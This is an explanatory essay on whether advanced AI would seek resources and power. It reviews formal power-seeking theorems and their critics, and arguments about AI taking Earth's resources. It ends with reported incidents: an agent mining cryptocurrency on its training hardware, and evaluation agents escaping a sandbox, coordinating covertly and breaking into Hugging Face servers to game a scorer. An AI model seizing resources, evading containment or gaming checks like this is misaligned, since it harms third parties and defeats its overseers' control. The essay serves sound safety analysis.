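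Now suppose the agent also gets w points for every 1 in h. The difference between h's best and worst states is 4w, and h's energy is worth 2 extra points in g. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees that the agent will take energy from h if 4w is less than 2, so if w is less than a half. In this range it still burns all of h.

When w is between a half and 1, the theorem guarantees nothing, but the agent still burns two of h's bits, the 0 and one of the 1s, and ends up with X111 in g and two 1s in h. When w is above 1, it burns bits in g to turn h into 1111. Leaving h as it was scores as well as any other option only when w is exactly 1.

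If people live in region h and like it in state 1011, caring more about h makes the agent improve it by the agent's own standards rather than leave them in peace. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would be bad for people because human preferences are complicated and the agent's score is unlikely to match them.

They also use the model to answer people who expect a superintelligence to ignore us because space has so much more energy. They argue that more energy elsewhere wouldn't protect us if the agent could still gain by taking ours as well. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in plants and other living things. On those figures, the record pi calculation used about as much energy as the living things on 155 square metres contain.

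This reply depends on the agent always being able to use more resources. If we add a region of four bits that nobody cares about, the agent that is indifferent to h can use up those bits and score 4 without touching h. It can't score higher, because g has only four bits to set. So the reply is weaker for bounded goals, which an agent can fully achieve with limited resources.

### An agent that never has to think

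The agent in this model always takes the best strategy open to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't say how it finds that strategy, because the agent doesn't need to search for it. It would play perfect chess without a processor, for example. It has no use for hardware that would let it search further ahead, run more copies of itself or check its reasoning, so the model can't be used to show that an agent would want hardware for those purposes.

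Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource, after which it could act more often. But they call this kind of solution crude and somewhat ad hoc. They leave the incentives to acquire computing power and to become more rational to future work on agents with limited abilities.

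The agent also knows exactly what each action will do. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that a real AI would have parts that fail and would depend on power plants, chip makers and technicians that it didn't fully understand. If it took resources from them, it might destroy something it needed. Neyer, who worked on data centre reliability at Google, says it is very hard to get a robot to reseat an optical cable reliably. He therefore suspects that the AI's safest option may be to look after the people who maintain its hardware. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this is a good argument against killing people suddenly but not against gradually replacing them with machines.

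### Power as access to options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examine which situations would be good for an agent if we didn't know its goal, without modelling a pool of resources. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in the study of systems that learn from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, actions move the agent from one state to another, and at every step the agent gets a reward that depends on its current state. A discount rate, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent.

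Their formula for the power of a state s, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each state, and R(s) is the reward for the state the agent starts in. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly for that goal. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't change. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by their likelihood. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

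Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off. From the kitchen it can stay, go into the garden or switch itself off, and once off it stays off. Its goal assigns a reward of 0.5 to the kitchen, 0.8 to the garden and 0.1 to being off, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it starts in the kitchen, its best plan is to go to the garden and stay there. It gets 0.5 now and 0.8 at every later step, which adds up to 7.7 after discounting. Subtracting the initial 0.5 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the reward for the best place it can reach. If it starts switched off, the same calculation gives 0.1.

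POWER averages such results over many goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average reward for being off is 1/2, so being off has a POWER of 1/2. From the kitchen, the robot can pick the best of three states. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the kitchen has a POWER of 3/4. If somebody locks the garden door, the robot can choose between only two states from the kitchen, and the kitchen's POWER falls to 2/3.

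In this model, a resource counts only through the states it lets an agent reach. The robot doesn't own the garden, but owning it wouldn't change the calculation. Having a key would also make no difference if the owner always opened the door for the robot. If the owner sometimes refused, a key would raise the robot's POWER because the robot could get into the garden more reliably.

The gains also shrink quickly if goals are random in this way. An agent that can choose among n such states has a POWER of n/(n + 1). With 99 states it has 0.99, and doubling the number to 198 adds only about half a percentage point. An agent that already has many options may therefore have little reason to give up much for more, although a particular goal might depend on one option it lacks.

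### What "most" goals means

Turner and colleagues prove results about "most" reward functions, by which they mean most of the ways to shuffle a given goal's rewards among the states. For the robot, there are six ways to assign 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the kitchen, the garden and being off. Switching off is best in the two arrangements that give it 0.8, and staying on is best in the other four.

In the proof, we pair each arrangement that favours switching off with one that favours staying on, by swapping the rewards for switching off and for the garden. The two remaining arrangements, in which the kitchen is best, also favour staying on. The same argument works in larger environments as long as the options left by one action include a relabelled copy of all the options left by the other. "Most" then means that, whichever goal we start from, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour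 the action with more options as favour the other one.

The majority can be much larger. In a building with 99 rooms and an off switch, switching off would be best in only 1 per cent of the shuffles, provided the robot could reach every room and all the rewards were different. Turner and colleagues extend this to Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost gets stuck on one final screen but one who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding the ghost therefore tends to be best for an agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run, even if its goal has nothing to do with the normal score.

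However, having more POWER isn't always better. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north keeps three places to settle within reach, with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east keeps only two, with a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is still the best move for two thirds of randomly chosen goals, because going north would be a detour for an agent that wants one of those two places. Step 3 of the numbered argument has to address the same problem, since gaining more options isn't guaranteed to be part of the best plan.

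The theorems don't cover the acquisition of resources directly. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of others. They also say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The conjecture is plausible, because energy, money and tools tend to open up more states. But a proof would have to show that taking them opens up more states than it closes off. Turner and colleagues also don't yet have a formal account of when seeking POWER takes it away from others.

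### Do the shuffles tell us what people will build?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that neither set of theorems supports the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. One of his main objections is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems. Designers don't shuffle rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral value of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

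Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that their results show what to expect without prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Tarsney explains how a result about most possible goals could matter even if designers are careful. If most goals favour seeking power, developers have to remove that tendency from a system, and they may find it hard to be sure they have succeeded before they deploy it. The theorems are therefore one premise of a longer argument, which also assumes that a system's goals will be difficult to control. Tarsney isn't sure they will be.

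Thorstad has a more technical objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting one sheep or counting two sheep. A robot that enters Dreamland can move freely around it but never leave. If the robot can choose between the kitchen, the garden and 98 Dreamland states, then a Dreamland state is best in 98 per cent of the shuffles. By the same reasoning that led us to expect the robot to avoid the off switch, we should now expect it to count sheep forever.

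Defenders of the theorems can say that a sensible agent would see that the sheep states are much the same, but then they have to look at what agents actually value instead of counting states. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case people could prevent AI systems from causing trouble by offering them a Dreamland.

This is a serious problem for predicting what real systems will do directly from the number of shuffles, because that number depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It is less of a problem for the convergence argument when we know something about the goal. The pi AI would avoid Dreamland even if Dreamland contained a billion states, because none of them would produce any digits. It would avoid the off switch for the same reason, and we can see this without counting anything.

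Thorstad is also unimpressed by the theorems about regions. He says it is obvious that an agent that cares nothing for us won't treat us well, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about their welfare. In the Bit Universe, someone has to choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. Designers could make that weight large, and the agent would then bring resources into the region from elsewhere.

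In the four-bit example, an agent that gave h a weight of 2 would turn it into 1111 at g's expense. That would help the people in h if they wanted more 1s. If they wanted something the agent's score left out, a larger weight would make the agent work harder on the wrong thing. So Thorstad's solution needs the right score as well as the right weight. He suggests safeguards, such as having an agent ignore any action that it thinks people would probably judge catastrophic. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's examples show whether developers could make a superintelligence do this reliably, which is a question about alignment.

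### Goals drawn at random

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, takes seriously the idea that a superintelligence could want anything, so he gives his imaginary agent, Sia, random desires and asks what we could predict about her choices. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires and that give her more choices later. In a draft of the paper, he reports no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or acquiring resources.

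In his model, Sia's desires assign a number to every possible way the world could turn out, measuring how much she would like it. We expect every world to suit her equally well on average, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. So for any two options in a single decision, such as taking a server and leaving it, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

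With three or more options, Sia can be slightly more likely to choose some than others. An option that leads to one world for certain could be wonderful or terrible for her, while an option that might lead to any of a hundred worlds will usually be near average, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. The best option is therefore more likely to be one with a predictable result. In Gallow's illustration, Sia is 38 per cent likely to choose one option, 33 per cent likely to choose another and 29 per cent likely to choose a third, which is a real bias but hardly enough to make catastrophe the default outcome.

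The bias towards later choices can be much stronger. Suppose Sia sees a different prize every day for ten days and must take exactly one, which ends the game. If she can commit to a plan in advance, and each plan is equally likely to suit her best, she has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day, because nine of the ten plans involve waiting. Waiting for a prize isn't the same as acquiring resources, though Gallow allows that the two may overlap in particular decisions. Taking over the world might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since she would have fewer other agents to deal with.

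One reason Gallow finds no bias towards resources in single decisions is that Sia's desires give each combination of means and end its own random score, so a resource can't work as a means to an end. The pi AI prefers a world where it takes a server and computes a million extra digits to one where it does neither, because it cares about the digits and not about how it got them. Sia's scores for those two worlds are random and independent, so she might love the extra digits but hate having taken the server.

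Gallow sets things up this way because a real agent could care about anything, including how it spends its time, and he thinks we shouldn't assume such preferences away. An AI that wants to calculate pi might not want to stop calculating long enough to take over the world. But if we expect AI systems to care mainly about outcomes, as the people who build them usually intend, we can infer little from his result about whether they will seek resources. His result does show that complete ignorance of agents' goals isn't enough to support the convergence thesis, which needs some assumption about what they care about.

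### How much the thesis predicts

Tarsney thinks the earlier theorems give the thesis only limited support, because they assume particular kinds of goals or environments. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into separate regions, and Turner and colleagues assume rewards that add up over time. His own model is a decision tree, in which the agent makes choices and chance events happen until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent's goal can rank these outcomes in any way. Like Turner and colleagues, he treats our ignorance of the goal as a reason not to favour any outcome over another.

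If one branch of the tree allows an agent to do everything that another branch allows, and more, it can't be worse for any goal. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face.

Some pairs of options can't be put in such a ranking. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A safe option lets the agent choose freely between two of them. A gamble gives it a 50 per cent chance of a free choice among seven others and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with the last one. If the agent wants only one particular outcome, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, the safe option has a 20 per cent chance of getting it and the gamble has a 40 per cent chance. If the agent instead wants only to avoid one outcome, again equally likely to be any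 of the ten, the safe option always succeeds and the gamble fails 5 per cent of the time. Which option is better therefore depends on the kind of goal the agent has.

Many real choices about resources are like this. For example, an AI might have to choose between renting a modest number of servers indefinitely and risking everything for a data centre, and we can't use the thesis to predict which it will choose. The main exception is an agent close to absolute power.

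### Which readings the models support

| | Training and running readings | Control reading |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Computing power only crudely represented | Direct support, for anything that unlocks useful actions elsewhere |
| Turner and colleagues | Room for both, if they improve the agent's plans | Conjecture only |
| Gallow | No bias towards cognitive enhancement | No bias towards acquiring resources |
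| Tarsney | No separate treatment of computing | Strongest for agents close to absolute power |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to proving what Omohundro argued about matter and energy. Their model can also give an agent a reason to take computers, but only as equipment. The pi AI could take a server to compute digits, just as a paperclip maximiser could take a wire-bending machine, but not to help it decide what to do next, because the model assumes it already knows. The running reading covers both uses, but the theorems apply only to the first. The model counts technology as a resource but not a better mind, so the theorems don't directly support the training reading.

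In an appendix about agents with limited abilities, Turner and colleagues point out that some way of acting would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best plan the agent knows about instead of the best plan there is.

In one example, an agent could end up in any of five places. It can easily find three of them, but reaching either of the other two takes one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find the three easy places has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. The world is the same in each case, so the increase comes only from the agent's better knowledge and planning.

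Training could produce this kind of improvement, and so could more compute at runtime, by letting an agent search for longer. But the definition takes the agent's plans as given and doesn't include what improving them would require. Turner and colleagues don't prove that agents would seek the improvement, or that they would prefer to get it from more chips rather than a better algorithm.

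## How much an agent would acquire

The numbered argument implies only that an AI would acquire some resources, which could mean taking one extra server and then stopping. Bostrom makes the much stronger claim that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, to acquire resources without limit. This is true only if the agent would always gain more from the next server, power station or star than it would give up to get it.

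### Why Bostrom expects no stopping point

Bostrom's argument depends on further resources becoming very easy to acquire. He expects an advanced agent to build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The agent would need to build only one successful probe, because that probe and its copies would make the others. If their number kept doubling, one probe would become 275 billion after 38 doublings, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way.

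The result would be a sphere of infrastructure that grew at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach. So "unlimited" means the agent would never choose to stop, though physics would eventually stop it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, reports his estimate that the agent could gain at least 10^85 computing operations, enough to run 10^58 human lives in software.

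If resources are this easy to acquire, they don't need to be very useful to be worth acquiring. Even the agent that cares only about one small region could use the rest of the universe to plan and to strengthen its defences. Bostrom thinks the agent might keep acquiring resources indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before, because acquiring them would also keep getting easier.

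Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can recount them in case it made a mistake, check that they meet the specification, check its checking equipment, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test makes success very slightly more certain. But Bostrom says the AI would acquire those resources only if doing so has no downside that matters to it and it has no better option. People often leave out this condition when they repeat the example.

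A superintelligent AI might not acquire resources on a cosmic scale. Nobody has built a self-reproducing probe, so nobody knows how many resources one would take. Another civilisation may already have claimed some of the universe. Some goals would also give the AI reason not to expand, such as keeping nature unspoiled or staying within the solar system, and developers might deliberately give it goals like these.

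Even if these doubts are correct, people on Earth would be little safer. An AI whose probes ran into an alien civilisation three stars away would already have had plenty of time to use up our planet.

### Discounting the future

Many agents might value resources less the longer they have to wait for them, which could seem to guarantee that they eventually stop acquiring more. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume an agent can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Discounting at a constant yearly rate shrinks the value of future resources exponentially, which eventually outweighs cubic growth.

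Bostrom replies in a footnote that the discount also shrinks the value of resources the agent will use in the future. Suppose launching a probe uses 10 units of resources and brings in 50 units a century later. If the agent values resources each year at 99 per cent of their value the year before, the 50 units are worth about 18 at the time of launch, so it should launch the probe. If the launch is a thousand years away, both the 10 units and the 50 units are worth very little to the agent today, but the 50 are still worth more. The agent will therefore make the same choice when the time comes.

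The discount does matter for the delay between launching a probe and benefiting from it. If the agent valued each year at 98 per cent of the year before, the 50 units would be worth less than 7 at launch, and it would never send the probe. Even at 99 per cent, it would not send one if the delay were longer than about 160 years. Bostrom's reply assumes that this delay stays roughly constant, but an expanding agent might face longer gaps between useful places, particularly between galaxies. However, a whole star would presumably be worth far more than five times the resources used on a probe, which would justify a much longer wait.

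An agent might also care only about what happens before a certain date. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.25 light-years away, according to *On Eating the Sun*. A signal would take about 8.5 years to get there and back, so an AI on Earth that cared only about what happened here in the next eight years could get no use from any star but ours. It could still want everything closer. If the pi AI had to compute as many digits as possible by midnight, it would have no use for a power station that takes years to build, but it could use every server it was able to break into that afternoon.

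### One more joule

According to Arbital, an agent would use every available joule if it could always improve its plan by using one more. This condition offers a more general test of a goal. A paperclip maximiser passes, and so does an AI that only wants to keep a single button pressed, because it can always make success slightly more certain. In Arbital's example, the AI builds fortresses around the button and stores energy for repairs.

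The 32-paperclip AI can meet the condition for the same reason. Its goal has a definite end, but the AI can never be completely certain of having reached it. Limiting what the AI is asked to make therefore doesn't by itself limit what it takes. A task fails the condition only if it has some plan that no extra joule would improve.

The condition is easiest to meet when nobody can resist, which is the situation Bostrom has in mind. If people can resist, their response could make the plan with the extra joule worse.

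The condition is sufficient for using every joule, but an agent could fail it and still use an enormous amount of energy. For example, more energy might remain useful to the agent until it had used all the energy in the solar system.

### Where acquisition stops

Suppose an AI has one job, and its chance of success with n units of some resource is 1 − 0.1^n. Each extra unit cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%.

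| Units | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

If acquiring a unit has no downside, the AI never has a reason to stop, because the next one always helps. But suppose acquiring each unit is as bad for the AI as losing 0.1 percentage points of success. The third unit is worth having, since it adds 0.9 points. The fourth adds only 0.09, so the AI stops at three.

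The nth unit adds 9 × 0.1^n to the chance of success, so the AI buys only one more unit if units become ten times cheaper. If they become a thousand times cheaper, it stops at six. When returns diminish this quickly, even a tiny fixed cost per unit keeps acquisition modest.

The AI might still stop even if the cost falls with each unit. If the first unit costs 0.1 points and each later one costs half as much as the one before, the AI stops at five. Acquisition continues forever only if the cost falls at least as fast as the benefit, which here falls by a factor of ten each time.

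Self-reproducing probes avoid the problem because the agent only has to launch the first one. After acquiring three units, the AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, so more resources can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If launching a probe would lower that chance by less than 0.1 points, and the probe would bring in enough resources to remove nearly all of the remaining risk, the AI should launch it. So the same AI could stop at three servers if it had to acquire them one at a time, but colonise the galaxy if it could do so with one such launch.

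An AI that cares only about finishing its job doesn't see spending money or using up steel as bad in itself, so it needs some other reason to stop acquiring resources. Taking another unit might delay the job, for example, or provoke somebody into interfering with it. Otherwise, developers would have to make the AI count resource use as a drawback, and they would have to get this right before it became powerful enough to ignore everybody else.

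Developers could instead give the AI a goal that it can completely satisfy. This is known as satisficing, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon. If any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success earned full marks, the AI would need only three units. They doubt that this would be safe, because building a powerful second AI that did maximise the chance of success would also earn full marks. If the first AI could easily do the job itself, it would have no reason either to choose that plan or to avoid it.

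Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a lazy person who can create hard-working genies. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he also argues that training is unlikely to produce a fully satisfiable AI by accident. Training might give an AI a hundred preferences. If 99 could be satisfied with few resources but the last could always benefit from a little more energy, the AI as a whole would always want more energy.

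This is a good reason not to rely on luck, but Yudkowsky doesn't show how likely training is to produce a preference with no limit. Even if training did produce one, it might be so weak that small disadvantages would outweigh it.

His other argument is that easygoing AIs may be possible but are hard to sell, so companies will choose to build other kinds. If OpenAI made an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This argument is convincing for AIs that refuse to work, but less so for AIs that work hard on a task and then stop, which customers would probably prefer to ones that kept using their electricity.

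A reader commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the essay, mentions HexHex, a program trained to play Hex. Once its win is secure, HexHex often delays finishing the game, and its developers struggled to train it to finish quickly. This shows that a system can pursue a goal very capably without rushing when nothing depends on speed. But the delay doesn't lower HexHex's chance of winning, so it isn't an example of an AI leaving useful resources alone.

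A penalty for large effects on the world would give the AI a reason to stop acquiring resources even if more would be slightly useful. Arbital's exception requires both this kind of penalty and a goal that the AI can achieve with limited effort. The penalty alone might not be enough. If the pi AI lost the equivalent of 10 trillion digits for every server it took, it would still take any server that could compute 100 trillion. A bigger penalty would prevent that theft, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

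The penalty is also hard to define. Arbital warns that an AI with a patch added to its goal may look for the nearest strategy that the patch doesn't rule out. For example, if the penalty applied only to resources the AI itself controlled, the AI could create another AI to control them. Developers would need a measure of side effects that included what the AI's helpers did, and what their helpers did.

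**Rivals.** Other powerful agents can limit how much an AI gets without reducing how much it wants. Bostrom says we don't understand these situations well. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would urgently want to stop people from building a competitor, because it might have to share the universe with that competitor. A group of superintelligences that had already agreed to share would have the same reason to keep out new members. So rivalry could lead an AI to take more, as with the two AIs that wanted the same river site.

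An AI could also create its own rivals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that a paperclip maximiser might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs it might not be able to control. Salib raises the same problem about an AI's successors. The problem would be much smaller for an AI that could make exact copies of itself.

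### Would an AI leave people their share?

Even an AI with unlimited wants might seem to have little reason to bother with Earth. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argues that AIs are suited to living away from Earth and humans aren't, so AIs and human minds copied into computers will be the ones to colonise space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares read him as claiming that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

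They reply, as they do when discussing their model, that the AI could take Earth's energy too, and would leave it alone only if taking it used more resources than it provided.

Yudkowsky makes the same reply about sunlight. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, it could leave a hole for Earth's sunlight and lose only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, less than one part in two billion. But the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to, since he would need a reason to want you to have it.

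Several commenters object to this comparison. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity by one estimate, so a prediction that he would spare a little for others would be right. He also has billions of possible recipients, whereas there is only one Earth. Another commenter says that people would be asking to keep something they already have, so a better comparison would be a man whose small company Arnault had taken over, and who asked for $77 a year so that he wouldn't starve.

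These objections to the example are reasonable, but they all assume that Arnault cares about other people at least a little. Yudkowsky says he means only to refute the idea that an AI with no such concern would spare us because the solar system is big. He is right on that narrow point, because an AI that gains nothing from leaving the hole open has no reason to do so, however small the hole is.

The size of the solar system matters much more if the AI cares slightly about us, because sparing us would take only a tiny share of its resources. Abundance alone gives it no reason to do so, but one commenter cites the view of the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to us. If it cared even a billionth as much about our survival as about all its other uses for the Sun's energy, it would leave the hole that lets sunlight reach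 Earth, provided that was all we needed.

Leaving a hole in the shell might not be enough to spare us, though. Another commenter points out that the shell would give off heat, which could make Earth too hot unless the AI redirected it. The AI might also want the planet itself. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, but it makes up about 1 part in 450 of the mass of the planets. If the AI could also take material from the Sun, Earth's share would fall to about 3 parts in a million. How much the AI would give up by sparing us therefore depends on which resource it is short of.

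An AI that cares a little about humans might also care about the wrong thing. It might value something that resembles human happiness and produce it in a form that no human would choose. Some commenters find this more frightening than an AI that doesn't care about humans at all.

The AI might even have a selfish reason to spare us. If it suspected that it was in a simulation, or that it would one day meet a more powerful civilisation, it might worry about being judged on how it had treated its creators. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything for taking our sunlight would outweigh the benefit of taking it. But this reason holds only if the AI thinks such a judge is more likely to punish it for taking the sunlight than for wasting it, and it is hard to see how the AI could know which is more likely.

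### Trade or seizure

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser are optimistic for a different reason. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall expects powerful AIs to behave ethically in order to benefit from trade, while Waser thinks cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. If Hall or Waser is right, the AI would leave people their resources because it could gain more by trading or cooperating with them.

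Yudkowsky accepts that two parties can benefit from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

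But this compares trade only with leaving each other alone, and Arbital's plane-ticket test also requires comparing it with taking Sylvania's land. Suppose an AI could get 5 units of value a year by trading with the people on some land, or 100 by covering the land with its own machines. It would do better to take the land unless it lost more than 95 units a year by doing so.

Critics on LessWrong say that Yudkowsky ignores the resources an AI would use to overcome resistance. They point to countries with very small armies, which often survive next to powerful neighbours, largely because war is expensive and trade is usually cheaper. They add that AIs will start out in a world with laws and contracts and, unlike animals, can negotiate with us. Other commenters reply that a superintelligence might develop weapons that let it overcome resistance with almost no effort, and that laws last only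 as long as somebody powerful enough has a reason to enforce them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise think Waser's argument works only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

In the more optimistic *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Thompson argues that even an unopposed AI could have an interest in keeping people productive, just as a dictator who taxes his subjects does. If people produce 100 units a year and need to keep 40 of them, the AI could take all 100 once or 60 every year. Taking 60 a year would give it 120 units by the end of the second year. Thompson concludes that people fare worst only when they can't punish the AI, can't move to a rival's territory, and face an AI that doesn't care about the long term.

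The calculation assumes that the AI's best source of income is what people produce, so the AI's patience protects people only while nothing else can do their work better. If machines could produce 500 units a year using the same land and energy, a patient AI would have even more reason than an impatient one to replace us, because it would collect the extra income for longer.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests that an AI might spare people in case they proved useful later. An AI uncertain about the future could well want to keep that option. However, it might need only a few thousand people for this, and the post says that some versions of the arrangement would resemble domestication.

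### How much would be dangerous?

Whether a threat requires unlimited acquisition depends on which resource the AI is after.

If "resources" means what an AI needs for training, an agent might need only enough compute for one unauthorised training run, and its developer might already own all the chips for it. The danger would come from what the successor trained in that run did.

On the running reading, too, an AI would need to acquire little. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that compresses itself to run on less hardware and hides copies in unlikely places, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert. Everybody else would have as much electricity as before, but people could no longer be sure of switching the AI off. With more hardware, the AI could also do more harm. In the idealised calculation of how many copies a training cluster could run, 1 per cent of the cluster's capacity was enough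 for 7,000 copies. If they were all good at breaking into computers, they could be dangerous without acquiring anything else.

The control reading covers two kinds of threat. An AI that harmed people simply by using things they needed would have to use a great deal. Taking 15 per cent of the world's electricity, for example, would mean using about ten times as much as all data centres now use. An AI that wanted to stop people from interfering with it might need much less, if it could gain control of the right weapons, factories or officials. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prevent interference first and acquire most of its resources later.

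An AI could pose either kind of threat without wanting the whole universe. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that took all of that sunlight and never wanted more would have less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output, but people could not grow food.

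## What AI systems have been seen to acquire

The AIs in the argument so far are mostly hypothetical, but in 2025 and 2026 developers reported real systems that took computing power, access keys and control of other people's servers, though nobody had told them to. The important questions in each case are what the system acquired, which reading of "resources" it fits, whether the task called for it, and whether the system took more than the task needed.

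### Mining cryptocurrency on training hardware

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code, used some of the graphics chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from a server to an outside address. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfigured server or an intruder, but the traffic kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, and it coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

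The agent took computing power, but this doesn't fit the running reading well, because the chips weren't running more copies of the agent or letting it think for longer. It fits the training reading even less, since mining took compute away from the process that was making the agent more capable. The money that mining produces belongs under the control reading, but it helps only an agent that can spend it, and the developers don't mention any earnings or attempted purchases in their account of the incident.

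The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. That phrase combines two different explanations, because an agent pursues an instrumental goal on purpose, whereas a side effect is unintended. If ROME mined coins to pay for more servers, it behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot. If it ran a mining program because it was trying out commands and its training data contained many such programs, it had no use for the money. The published account is consistent with both explanations.

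### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in a sandbox, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. Some of the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

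METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on this message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part.

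According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents collected access keys for Hugging Face and other services, ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a container (a small, isolated computing environment) rented by a customer of another cloud company. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The research model carried out most of the activity.

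This fits the control reading best, because the agents mainly gained access and information. They used the captured machines to run scripts, move files and reach other systems, not to run more copies of the models. Their access wasn't secure, and Hugging Face revoked it on 13 July, locking out the remaining agents.

Each agent also had a limited budget of running compute for its task. When the agent that started the main message board came across a copy with the same task and a much larger budget, it gave the copy its notes so that the copy could continue the research. Other agents with little budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own results but might help the group. In these cases, the agents dealt with a shortage of running compute by dividing up the work, without acquiring more hardware.

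### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The task called for hacking, but not of Hugging Face. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation seems more likely for the agents on the message board, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In both reports, the agents sought access to Hugging Face as a way to get a passing score.

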